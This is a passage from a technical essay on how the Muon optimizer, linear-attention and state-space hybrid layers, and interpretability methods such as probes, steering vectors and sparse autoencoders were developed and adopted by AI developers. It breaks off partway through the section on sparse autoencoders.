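Jordan developed Muon for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss as quickly as possible. He posted the definition on X on 4 October 2024 and set a new record on 15 October by replacing AdamW with Muon. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin et al., 2024) reports that the new optimizer reached the performance of GPT-2 small 1.35 times as fast. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to match GPT-2 XL on one benchmark took 10 hours on eight H100 GPUs with Muon and 13.3 hours with AdamW.

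In *Muon*, a blog post, Jordan argued that papers about optimizers are poor evidence. He wrote that the literature is full of optimizers that claimed to beat AdamW, often by a lot, but that nobody adopted. Companies spend billions of dollars on training and want to spend less, so he reasoned that if they ignore a method that supposedly halves the cost, the research is probably flawed. In his view, the usual problem is a badly tuned baseline, because researchers tune their own optimizer carefully but run AdamW with whatever settings they have at hand.

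He proposed that new training methods should have to succeed in a competitive task. In such a task, the baseline is the previous record, which other people have already tried hard to improve. Competitors can also correct earlier errors. Each step takes longer with Muon than with AdamW, so if AdamW with better settings could make as much progress per step, anyone could set a new record by switching back to it. By the time of the post, seven researchers had set twelve further records, all using Muon.

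This is a good argument about small models, but runs in the contest last only minutes. At the end of the post, Jordan wrote that he didn't know whether Muon would work for models above 20 billion parameters trained on more than a trillion tokens, whether its calculations could be spread over a large cluster, or whether it would help with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Moonshot's scaling study

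Moonshot took up these questions in February 2025 in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Jianlin Su, the second author, had earlier proposed rotary position embeddings. Because Moonshot released the model, Moonlight is the first documented adoption of Muon by a frontier developer. It came less than five months after Jordan first described the optimizer.

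Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as Moonshot trained larger models on more text. The weights and layer outputs kept growing until they left the range in which 16-bit numbers are precise. Jordan's version had no weight decay, so Moonshot added the kind used in AdamW. The team tested this change by training a model with 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens. The original Muon learned faster at first, but Muon with weight decay finished with a lower loss than the original or AdamW.

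A second change corrected the size of the updates. The squared entries of any matrix add up to the same total as its squared singular values. An $A \times B$ matrix whose singular values are all 1 therefore has a typical entry of $\sqrt{1/\max(A,B)}$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix this is 1/64, and for a 4,096 by 16,384 matrix it is 1/128, so the larger matrix would change half as fast for no good reason. Moonshot cancelled the effect by multiplying by $\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$. It then multiplied by 0.2 to match the typical size of AdamW's updates:

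$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\big(0.2\sqrt{\max(A,B)}\;O + \lambda W\big)$$

With this scaling, a developer can keep the learning rate and weight decay it has already tuned for AdamW. Trying Muon on a large model then takes much less compute, because the developer can avoid a compute-heavy search for new settings. PyTorch now includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's scaling and Moonshot's.

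The third change was to the software. Large training runs divide the optimizer's stored numbers among many GPUs. This is easy with AdamW because each GPU can update its own weights without using the rest, but Muon needs the entire matrix to calculate an update. In Moonshot's version, each GPU gathers the missing parts of its matrices, calculates the full update and discards what it doesn't need. Liu and colleagues report that this requires no more than 25% more communication than AdamW, and that the optimizer usually takes 1% to 3% as long as the main calculation.

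*Dion* (2025), which proposes a competing optimizer, objected that Jordan's figure of 0.5% assumes no GPU repeats another's work. It said that GPUs do repeat some work in Moonshot's version, and that the extra computation would become serious for a model the size of Llama 3 405B. Engineers have since found other ways to divide the work. NVIDIA, for example, built an optimizer that gives each GPU whole layers.

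### Half the compute?

Moonshot's best-known result is that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52% of the compute. The team trained five sizes of model, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and searched for good AdamW settings, which they then reused for Muon. They fitted a curve to each optimizer's results, with $C$ for compute:

$$L_{\text{Muon}} = 2.506\,C^{-0.052}, \qquad L_{\text{AdamW}} = 2.608\,C^{-0.054}$$

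AdamW's exponent is slightly larger, so its loss falls slightly faster as compute grows. If the curves held at larger scales, Muon's advantage would gradually shrink. The exponents are too close together and too heavily rounded to predict by how much.

Moonshot also trained a copy of Moonlight with AdamW and compared the two after 1.2 trillion tokens:

| Test | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.2% | 60.4% |
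| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 45.3% | 43.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.3% | 37.2% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.1% | 19.8% |

Muon's gains were largest in programming and mathematics, but it did worse on BBH. The comparison used only one pair of runs, which the team stopped long before the end of the planned schedule, when the learning rate was still high. Wen and colleagues later showed that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse as the learning rate falls, and they criticised Moonshot's study for relying on intermediate results.

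The fine-tuning results were less encouraging. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned both models with both optimizers. On GSM8K, the model trained with Muon throughout scored 68.0%, and the one trained with AdamW throughout scored 64.6%. Pretraining with AdamW and then fine-tuning with Muon gave 62.1%, the worst of the four combinations. When the team fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Muon gave 85.8% and Adam, a close relative of AdamW, gave 89.8%. A developer therefore can't get much from Muon by applying it to a model it already has, and has to wait for its next pretraining run.

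### Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek

*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from July, describes a much larger Moonshot model, which has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens with an optimizer it named MuonClip. The report came out nine months after Jordan first described Muon.

Moonshot added the "clip", called QK-clip, to stabilize training. With Muon, attention scores (the products of queries and keys) could become extremely large. QK-clip shrinks the query and key weights in an attention head when the head's largest score passes a limit. If the limit were 100 and a score reached 400, halving both sets of weights would bring it back to 100. Moonshot reports no loss spikes (sudden jumps in error) during the whole run.

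Zhipu, another Chinese developer, used Muon for its GLM-4.5 model in 2025. Moonshot appears to have kept using Muon for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the company's announcement (Kimi, 2026). *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on the model, lists "Per-Head Muon" among its features. The name suggests that Moonshot now equalises the singular values separately for each attention head. Liu and colleagues warned in 2025 that treating heads as separate matrices makes the updates too large unless the scaling accounts for each matrix's shape.

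DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with AdamW and switched to Muon for DeepSeek-V4 in 2026. The larger of the two V4 models has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* credits both Jordan's post and Moonshot's study, and the algorithm combines Jordan's update with Moonshot's weight decay and scaling. Like Moonshot, DeepSeek says it used the scaling so that it could reuse its AdamW settings.

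DeepSeek's one change to the core of the method was to run ten Newton-Schulz steps, eight with Jordan's coefficients and two with 2, −1.5 and 0.5. In the example above, this would bring both singular values to within 0.0001 of 1. It is unclear how much this helps. Moonshot had also tried ten steps, all with Jordan's coefficients, and found the result more accurate but the model no better. DeepSeek left out QK-clip because its architecture already normalises the queries and keys before attention, which keeps the scores from exploding.

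DeepSeek reports that Muon sped up convergence and made training more stable, but its account of the optimizer includes no measurements. Its decision to risk a run of this size on Muon is stronger evidence. It made that decision after another company had shown that the method worked at a trillion parameters.

### What closed developers use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not known to have disclosed which optimizer they used to train any of their current flagship models. Jordan's move to OpenAI makes it more likely that OpenAI uses Muon but doesn't confirm it.

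Published weights might offer a clue to whether a model was trained with Muon. Liu and colleagues at Moonshot compared a model trained with Muon to a copy trained with AdamW, and found that the singular values were more evenly spread in the Muon version for over 90% of the weight matrices. Someone could look for the same pattern in gpt-oss, but without an AdamW copy to compare against, it would be hard to tell whether an even spread came from the optimizer, the data or the architecture.

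### A test with tuned baselines

Wen and colleagues, all at Stanford, tested Jordan's complaint about baselines. They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million, 300 million and 520 million parameters, and tested a few of the optimizers on models of up to 1.2 billion. They trained the models on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" quantity of text, about 20 tokens per parameter, which is a common estimate of how much text makes the best use of a fixed compute budget.

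They tuned every optimizer, including AdamW, with equal effort. Starting from settings close to those in the original papers, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that reduced the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change helped. This would have taken too much compute for the largest models, so they fitted formulas to the best settings at smaller sizes and extrapolated. A full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters confirmed that the extrapolated settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

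The researchers measured each optimizer's speed-up by dividing the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same final loss by the number that optimizer had used. They found no speed-up greater than 1.4 times, though several earlier papers had claimed a factor of two.

Much of the difference came from the baselines, as Jordan had said. Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Giving every optimizer the same settings isn't fair either, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer, compared with 0.1 for AdamW.

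Muon was among the fastest optimizers, with a speed-up of 1.3 to 1.4 on the smallest models. This agrees with the 1.35 from the contest on a model of about the same size, although the contest measured time and Wen and colleagues counted tokens. At 1.2 billion parameters the speed-up fell to about 1.1. The Muon model averaged 66.98% across ten benchmarks, slightly below AdamW's 67.15%. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion parameters.

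The contest's figure was accurate for small models but did not carry over to larger ones. The contest also did not reveal the growing weights that Moonshot had to fix, probably because its runs are too short for the problem to appear. In a later contest, Parameter Golf, 623 of the 736 entries that named an optimizer used Muon or a variant, but competitors borrow freely from each other, so these entries are not independent tests.

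### Why the estimates disagree

Moonshot's 52% corresponds to a nearly twofold speed-up, at model sizes where Wen and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.1 to 1.4 times. Both teams searched for good AdamW settings. Moonshot settled on a learning rate of about 0.0009 for a 545-million-parameter model, while Wen and colleagues generally found values of 0.004 to 0.008 at 520 million. The two setups differ in other ways, so the difference in learning rates doesn't prove that Moonshot's baseline was badly tuned, but it could explain part of the gap in speed-ups.

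Batch size also affects how Muon compares with other optimizers. *Benchmarking Optimizers* (2025) ranked two others, AdEMAMix and MARS, first for models of 720 million parameters. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement with their own results to the smaller batches in that paper's most carefully tuned experiments, which had at most 100,000 tokens, compared with at least 400,000 in theirs. AdEMAMix and MARS are good at averaging out the noise in small batches, while Muon does better with large ones.

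Frontier developers use very large batches, which let them use more chips at once and finish training sooner. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested Muon under conditions much closer to theirs. One model, based on NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano V3, had 30 billion parameters and trained on three trillion tokens, and the other had 72 billion parameters and trained on one trillion. These runs used about 36 times as much compute as the largest in the Stanford study. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the ordinary batch size, and it continued to improve with larger batches while AdamW did not.

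This counts against the prediction that Muon's advantage would disappear at seven billion parameters, though these were mixture-of-experts models and the Stanford models were not. It also shows that token counts don't capture all of an optimizer's value. An optimizer that needs only 10% fewer tokens may still be worth a lot to a company if it can use twice as many GPUs efficiently.

### Sophia and Soap

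In May 2023, Stanford researchers published Sophia, an optimizer with a claimed twofold speed-up. Whereas AdamW divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent typical size, Sophia divides it by an estimate of the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weight changes. The idea comes from Newton's method. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, the gradient is $hw$, and dividing by the curvature $h$ gives $w$, the distance to the minimum. With the exact value of $h$, an optimizer could reach the minimum in one step, however steep or flat the curve.

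Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia for models below half a billion parameters. This finding is unusually credible because three of the four researchers, Hall, Ma and Liang, had helped to develop Sophia. The explanation fits Jordan's argument less well than simple neglect of the baseline would, because the Sophia team had tuned AdamW's learning rate. But their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which makes the best learning rate for AdamW much lower, so the rate they found was right only for that faulty setup. An open contest might well have exposed the problem, since anyone could have run AdamW in better software.

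No frontier developer appears to have documented using Sophia. In September 2025 Wen and colleagues wrote that new optimizers had generally not been adopted, with Kimi K2 as the one notable exception.

It is harder to explain why Moonshot and DeepSeek adopted Muon rather than Soap, which combines Adam with Shampoo. The Soap paper met Jordan's own standard. Its developers tuned AdamW separately and claimed a speed-up of 1.4, close to what Wen and colleagues later measured. Soap also overtook Muon when the models trained on at least eight times the Chinchilla quantity of text, and commercial models often train on far more than that.

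Memory is a likely reason. Soap stores additional matrices for every weight matrix, and Wen and colleagues had to split the weights into blocks to keep memory use manageable. Muon stores half as many running averages as AdamW.

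## State-space and linear attention layers

State-space and linear attention layers do the same job as full attention, bringing information from earlier tokens to the current one, but their memory stays the same size however long the text is. They have spread more slowly than Muon, which was used to train a trillion-parameter model within nine months of its first description. NVIDIA, Alibaba and Moonshot now use them in place of most full attention layers, but every developer that uses them has kept some full attention. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, built two models with linear attention and then went back to full attention.

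### A growing record or a fixed state

An attention layer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache. The cache grows with the text, and the model has to read all of it to produce each new token. FlashAttention made the attention calculation faster but didn't stop the cache from growing.

A recurrent layer keeps a state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates after each token. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) treat the choice between attention and recurrence as a question of compression. Attention doesn't compress the text at all, which makes it accurate but inefficient. A recurrent layer is more efficient, but it can use only what its state has preserved.

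NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives the dimensions of a model with both attention and Mamba layers. An attention layer has two key-value heads of width 128, so it stores $2 \times 2 \times 128 = 512$ numbers per token. A Mamba layer has 256 heads, each with a state of 64 by 128 numbers, for a total of 2,097,152.

| Length of text | Attention layer | Mamba layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.5 million numbers | 2.1 million |
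| 4,096 tokens | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 512 million | 2.1 million |

The attention layer needs less memory than the other layer for short texts, but about 244 times as much at a million tokens. NVIDIA had already reduced the attention layer's memory use by giving it fewer key-value heads than usual. With eight heads, a common number, the two layers would need the same amount of memory at 1,024 tokens.

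### From linear attention to Gated DeltaNet

The simplest linear attention layer, which Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives each token a query, a key and a value, as ordinary attention does. Its state is a matrix $S$:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The term $v_t k_t^\top$ is a grid of products, one for each pair of entries from the value and the key. To read the memory, the layer multiplies it by the query. Written out in full, the output is

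$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_t)$$

A linear attention layer weights each earlier value in proportion to the match between its key and the current query, without applying a softmax. This lets the layer add up the contributions in advance and discard the tokens. But it never removes anything from the sum, and it was much worse than ordinary attention at modelling language.

Mamba came from a different line of research, on state space models, which have their roots in control theory. Albert Gu was at Carnegie Mellon University and Tri Dao, who had led the work on FlashAttention, was at Princeton. For each channel (one of the numbers that represent a token), with input $x_t$, the layer calculates

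$$h_t = \bar{A}\,h_{t-1} + \bar{B}\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t$$

Here $h$ is the state, and $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$ depend on a step size $\Delta$. In the simplest case, with a single number as the state and a basic decay rate of 1, the rule becomes

$$h_t = e^{-\Delta}\,h_{t-1} + (1-e^{-\Delta})\,B\,x_t$$

If $\Delta$ is 0.01, the layer keeps 99% of its old state, and the new token changes it very little. If $\Delta$ is 5, the layer keeps less than 1%, which almost completely resets the state.

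Earlier state space models used the same $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ for every token, so they couldn't treat a name differently from a filler word. In Mamba, Gu and Dao calculated all three from the token, a method they called selection. This ruled out the mathematical shortcut that had made the earlier models fast to train, so they wrote a GPU program that, like FlashAttention, keeps large intermediate results in fast on-chip memory. In their tests, a three-billion-parameter Mamba matched Transformers twice its size and generated text about five times as fast as a Transformer of similar size.

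Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu published in 2024, is close to linear attention with one addition, a forgetting factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 that the layer calculates for each token:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, objected that this factor weakens every stored association equally. A layer that needs to forget one outdated fact has to weaken all the others too. Their Gated DeltaNet adds the delta rule, a learning rule from 1960. Rearranged slightly, the update is

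$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,\big(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1} k_t\big)\,k_t^\top$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the new value and the value the memory would have returned for that key. The layer writes only this correction, scaled by $\beta_t$, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a key of length one is paired first with the value 5 and later with 8. Plain linear attention adds the two values and returns 13. Gated DeltaNet, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both 1, calculates $5 + (8 - 5)$ and returns 8.

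Researchers added the delta rule to linear attention in 2021, but few people used it because training was slow. The original algorithm processed text one token at a time, which left most of a GPU's capacity unused. In 2024 Yang and others found a way to process the text in chunks, using matrix multiplications within each chunk and passing only the state from one chunk to the next. *Gated Delta Networks* extended this method to include forgetting.

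Yang was at MIT and worked on Gated DeltaNet as an intern at NVIDIA, where both co-authors were employees. The method therefore came from outside Alibaba and Moonshot, but partly from inside NVIDIA. Mamba and Mamba-2 came from outside all three companies.

### What a fixed state loses

The delta rule can correct an old value, but it can't make room for more keys than the state has dimensions. For example, a memory with two-number keys and one-number values can store 5 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under (0, 1), and return both correctly. If a third token then arrives with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 10, the memory would return 5.4 for that key, so Gated DeltaNet writes a correction of 4.6. The memory now returns 10 for the new key, but 7.76 instead of 5 for the first and 6.68 instead of 3 for the second.

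According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the state in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 is a 128 by 128 matrix. Such a matrix can hold at most 128 associations without any interference, while the text may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. Yang and colleagues measured the effect on models with 1.3 billion parameters by hiding an item in a longer text and asking for it:

| Hidden item and length of text | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet |
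|---|---|---|
| Number, 1,000 tokens | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Number, 8,000 tokens | 17.0% | 29.6% |
| Long random identifier, 1,000 tokens | 64.4% | 86.6% |
| Long random identifier, 4,000 tokens | 4.6% | 27.6% |

The better update rule helps, but both layers still fail most of the time at input lengths that are now common. A model can't rely on either layer's memory to copy an account number or find a function in a large program.

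### Why adopters mix the two

A few attention layers can restore exact recall because they can still access all the earlier text. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in such hybrid models, the linear layers help build the query that the attention layers use to look up the answer. This held for both Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, so the linear layers evidently do more than summarize the text.

Most of the documented hybrids have about three linear layers for every attention layer, so their cache grows about a quarter as fast as in a model that uses attention in every layer.

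| Model | Weights released | Linear layers | Other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | three in four | full attention |
| Qwen3.5 | early 2026 | about three in four | full attention |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 69 of 93 | full attention |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 36 of 48 | sparse attention |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 69 of 93 | sparse attention |

Alibaba was the first of the two companies to use Gated DeltaNet. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3-Next Accelerates* describes the release of Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model with this layer. The model was public by October 2025, at most ten months after the method. *Qwen3.5*, a post on Hugging Face, gives the ratio for Qwen3-Next's larger successor. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) says that Alibaba kept the same design through Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters according to the cloud company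 Vultr.

Moonshot modified Gated DeltaNet before using it. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the modified version, Kimi Delta Attention, which controls forgetting more finely by using a separate forgetting factor for each coordinate of the key instead of one for the whole state. The Moonshot team claimed that the resulting hybrid was the first to beat full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, on long texts and in reinforcement learning. They called it a drop-in replacement for full attention and released the code to run it.

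But the replacement changes other parts of the model. Linear layers process tokens in order, so they can supply information about position. *FG²-GDN* (2026), which follows Moonshot's design, therefore switches off rotary embeddings in its attention layers. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls K3 the first frontier-level model he knows of with no position embeddings anywhere.

NVIDIA uses Mamba-2 in hybrid models, which combine recurrent and attention layers. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) announced a family of hybrids that can read up to a million tokens. It appeared 24 months after Mamba, but NVIDIA had already adopted the hybrid design in its earlier Nemotron-H models. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), on a model built from Nemotron 3 Super, names Mamba-2 as the recurrent layer. NVIDIA also uses relatively few attention layers. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) copies the layout of the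 smallest Nemotron 3 model and describes it as having a small number of full-attention layers.

NVIDIA reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra generates text 5.9 times as fast as Zhipu's GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6, but only 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5, another hybrid. One would expect this pattern if the hybrid design accounted for much of the speed. But the models differ in size, and NVIDIA ran Nemotron on different serving software from the others, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the layers.

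None of these adoptions comes from a closed developer. Alibaba sells a hosted service, Qwen3.5-Plus, but the model behind it has public weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have no state-space or linear attention layers, though its closed models may differ.

### MiniMax's reversal

MiniMax-Text-01 and MiniMax-M1 combined full attention with Lightning Attention. This is linear attention with a fixed forgetting factor $\gamma$, as *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) sets out:

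$$S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

MiniMax returned to full attention in all 62 layers of its next model, M2. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that no variant using less compute reliably matched full attention in reasoning, coding and agent tasks.

Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, had already explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* MiniMax (2025) posted a copy on Hugging Face on 30 October, the day Moonshot published its claim that a hybrid could beat full attention.

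Sun's main reason was that the team's tests had missed a weakness in the hybrid. During the development of Text-01, the hybrid matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, including MMLU and MATH. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires connecting several separate facts. The team built a substitute test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But Sun didn't know whether the substitute would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other undiscovered weaknesses.

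He also thought the software was immature, and named three problems.

- Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding, so it is harder to store its state in fewer bits. MiniMax had met serious precision problems during M1's reinforcement learning.
- Servers save the work done on the start of a conversation and reuse it for the next request. With a KV cache this is simple, because the entries for the shared part are separate from the rest. A recurrent state mixes everything together, so the server has to save copies of it at useful points.
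- In speculative decoding, a cheap predictor drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. If the model rejects a draft, the server can delete the extra cache entries, but it can't simply subtract them from a recurrent state.

Sun wrote that, in theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention once the context exceeds a few thousand tokens. The Nemotron dimensions give a similar threshold for memory. Sun expected all three software problems to be solvable.

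MiniMax hasn't published scores for the linear hybrid that disappointed it. The M2 report instead compares full attention with sliding-window attention, in which some layers attend only to recent tokens. On one retrieval task, both models scored 99.0 at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens the windowed model scored 72.0 and the full-attention model 90.0. The team had also converted the windowed model from one that began pretraining with full attention. Sun believed that the model's retrieval patterns had formed early and that later training could hardly change them. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about hybrids that developers train from the start.

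Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, found that windowed hybrids matched or beat full attention once each head had a learned attention sink, as in gpt-oss. MiniMax had also tried sinks, and Sun had written that they were not the problem. The two companies' experiments differ in too many ways to show which is right.

In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025), whose team was building hybrids, replied that MiniMax had never said efficient attention had failed, though some readers took its decision as proof of that. Sun had written that the company was still working on efficient attention. In May 2026 a MiniMax research lead posted a diagram of a new sparse attention method, which *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) describes as a preview of the company's M3 model. According to the diagram, generation is 15.6 times as fast at a million tokens. MiniMax is therefore moving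 away from full attention again, but apparently towards sparse attention rather than linear layers.

### DeepSeek's alternative

DeepSeek also wanted to process long texts with less computation, but it kept the Transformer and designed its own form of sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a selection of earlier tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two alternating kinds of attention layer.

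The first, compressed sparse attention, uses learned weights to merge the keys and values of every $m$ tokens into one entry. A small, fast network called the indexer then scores all the merged entries against the current token. Finally, the layer performs ordinary attention, the computationally heavy step, on only the $k$ entries with the highest scores. If $m$ were 4, a million tokens would leave 250,000 entries for the indexer to score.

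The second kind, heavily compressed attention, merges many more tokens into each entry but attends to every entry. Both kinds also attend to the most recent tokens in uncompressed form, since nearby words usually matter most. Both have learned attention sinks, for which DeepSeek cites OpenAI and Xiao's group.

DeepSeek-V4's cache still grows with the text, but slowly. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much arithmetic per token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek says the cache is about 2% of what a common design with eight key-value heads would need. Replacing three quarters of the layers in that design with linear ones would, on its own, leave about 25%. Part of DeepSeek's saving comes from storing most of the numbers in eight bits instead of 16, so the comparison somewhat overstates the savings from sparse attention.

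This arithmetic probably explains the last two rows of the table of hybrids. When three in four layers are linear, the remaining quarter account for nearly all the computation on a very long text. Alibaba used a sparse method with its own indexer in those layers, and Moonshot used DeepSeek's, according to Raschka. Both companies now combine linear layers with sparse attention, though the two methods began as alternative solutions to the same problem.

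### Explanations for the delay

Weak recall is a good reason to keep some attention layers, but it doesn't explain why developers were slow to replace the others. A modest number of attention layers seems to solve most of the problem, and Yang and colleagues had already tested hybrids in 2024.

Immature software explains more of the delay. The delta rule lacked an efficient training algorithm for three years, and the companies that adopted its descendants did much of the remaining work themselves. Moonshot wrote its own GPU programs to train K3, as codepointer describes in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. SGLang built a shared memory pool for K3's two kinds of layer. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports further work on caching recurrent states and on speculative decoding, two of the three problems on Sun's list. Much of this code is now public, so the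 next adopter should have less work to do.

It is much harder to judge whether hybrids have weaknesses that appear only at scale. Alibaba and Moonshot have put linear layers into models of more than two trillion parameters and kept them in later releases, so they evidently found no weakness serious enough to make them abandon the design. But they could have missed one in the way MiniMax described. Checking would require training an otherwise identical full-attention model, which few companies would pay for. A developer that discovers the weakness in its main model has already paid for the training run.

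MiniMax's trouble may also have been specific to Lightning Attention, which shrinks a token's contribution by a fixed factor with each further token. If the factor is 0.99, the contribution falls below 1% after 500 tokens, whether the token was a comma or a name needed to answer the question. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet can vary how much they keep depending on the input. If this difference explains the trouble, MiniMax tested an early version of the idea and its result is weak evidence about later ones, but the company hasn't published the comparison that would settle it.

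## Interpretability methods: probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

Most interpretability methods help researchers find out what is happening inside a model without changing it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use several of them to test and monitor their models. Some of these methods began at universities and small nonprofits, but people and ideas have moved between these groups and the companies so often that it can be hard to tell which methods came from outside.

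All of these methods work on activations, the numbers a model computes afresh for each text, rather than on its weights, which stay fixed once training ends. After every layer, a language model represents each token as a list of activations called a vector, which has 1,600 entries in GPT-2 XL. The next layer uses these vectors to compute changes to their values, so the activations in the middle of a model contain much of the information it has extracted from the text so far. But the numbers have no labels, and people can't interpret them directly.

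### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a model's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method at the University of Montreal. For a yes-or-no question, the probe calculates

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $w$ has one learned weight for each entry of $x$, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability, as in DPO. To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on labeled texts, saves the activations at a chosen layer, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the predictions fit the labels. If $x$ is (2, −1, 0.5), $w$ is (1, 0.5, −2) and $b$ is 0, the weighted sum is 0.5 and the probe gives a probability of 62%.

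Alain and Bengio attached probes throughout ResNet-50, a network that identifies objects in photographs. The probes' error rate fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% near the end of the network. Later layers can't contain more information about a photograph than the pixels do, so the network must be rearranging the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. The researchers compared probes to thermometers and required that a probe never influence the model it measures.

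A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. This is a serious limitation for understanding the model, but it matters much less for monitoring, where the probe only has to be accurate.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector changes a running model's behaviour without changing its weights. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) computes one from just two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate".

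1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations at one layer, $h_+$ and $h_-$.
2. Subtract one from the other to get the steering vector, $v = h_+ - h_-$.
3. Run the model on the user's prompt. At the same layer, replace the activations $h$ with $h + c\,v$, where $c$ sets the strength, and let the remaining layers continue as usual.

Much of what the two prompts have in common cancels in the subtraction, leaving roughly the direction in which the model distinguishes love from hate. When Turner and colleagues gave a model the opening "I hate you because", it continued with an insult, but after they added the vector it continued with a declaration of love. A vector for weddings made GPT-2 XL mention them in over 90% of its answers, up from about 2%.

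Steering can also make a model's writing less fluent. On a standard set of prompts, a steering vector reduced the average toxicity of Meta's OPT model from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8. Both effects were smaller with Llama 3.

The idea has several origins. Other researchers had used the term "steering vector" in 2022 for vectors they found by a slower search, and another group independently developed a method much like Turner's in 2023. Turner was an independent researcher, and most of his co-authors were at nonprofits or a university, but the paper lists one, Monte MacDiarmid, at Anthropic. That listing comes from a later version of the paper, which includes experiments on Llama 3, a 2024 model, so it doesn't establish whether MacDiarmid was at Anthropic when the method first appeared. If he was, the method counts as joint work with Anthropic.

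### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering vectors require a researcher to choose a concept in advance, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate concepts without labels.

Many neurons (individual entries in a model's list of activations) respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to read a model one neuron at a time, as researchers had hoped to do. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in the space of activations, one for each concept. This works as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

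Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained a small network to rewrite each activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few such directions, called features:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^\top c$$

Each row of $M$ is one feature's direction, and $c$ gives the strength of every feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second step adds up the active features to rebuild the original vector. Training minimises

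$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term of the autoencoder's training loss penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. For Pythia-70M, a small open model whose activation vectors have 512 entries, an autoencoder with twice as many features as entries can use 1,024 directions to rebuild each vector.

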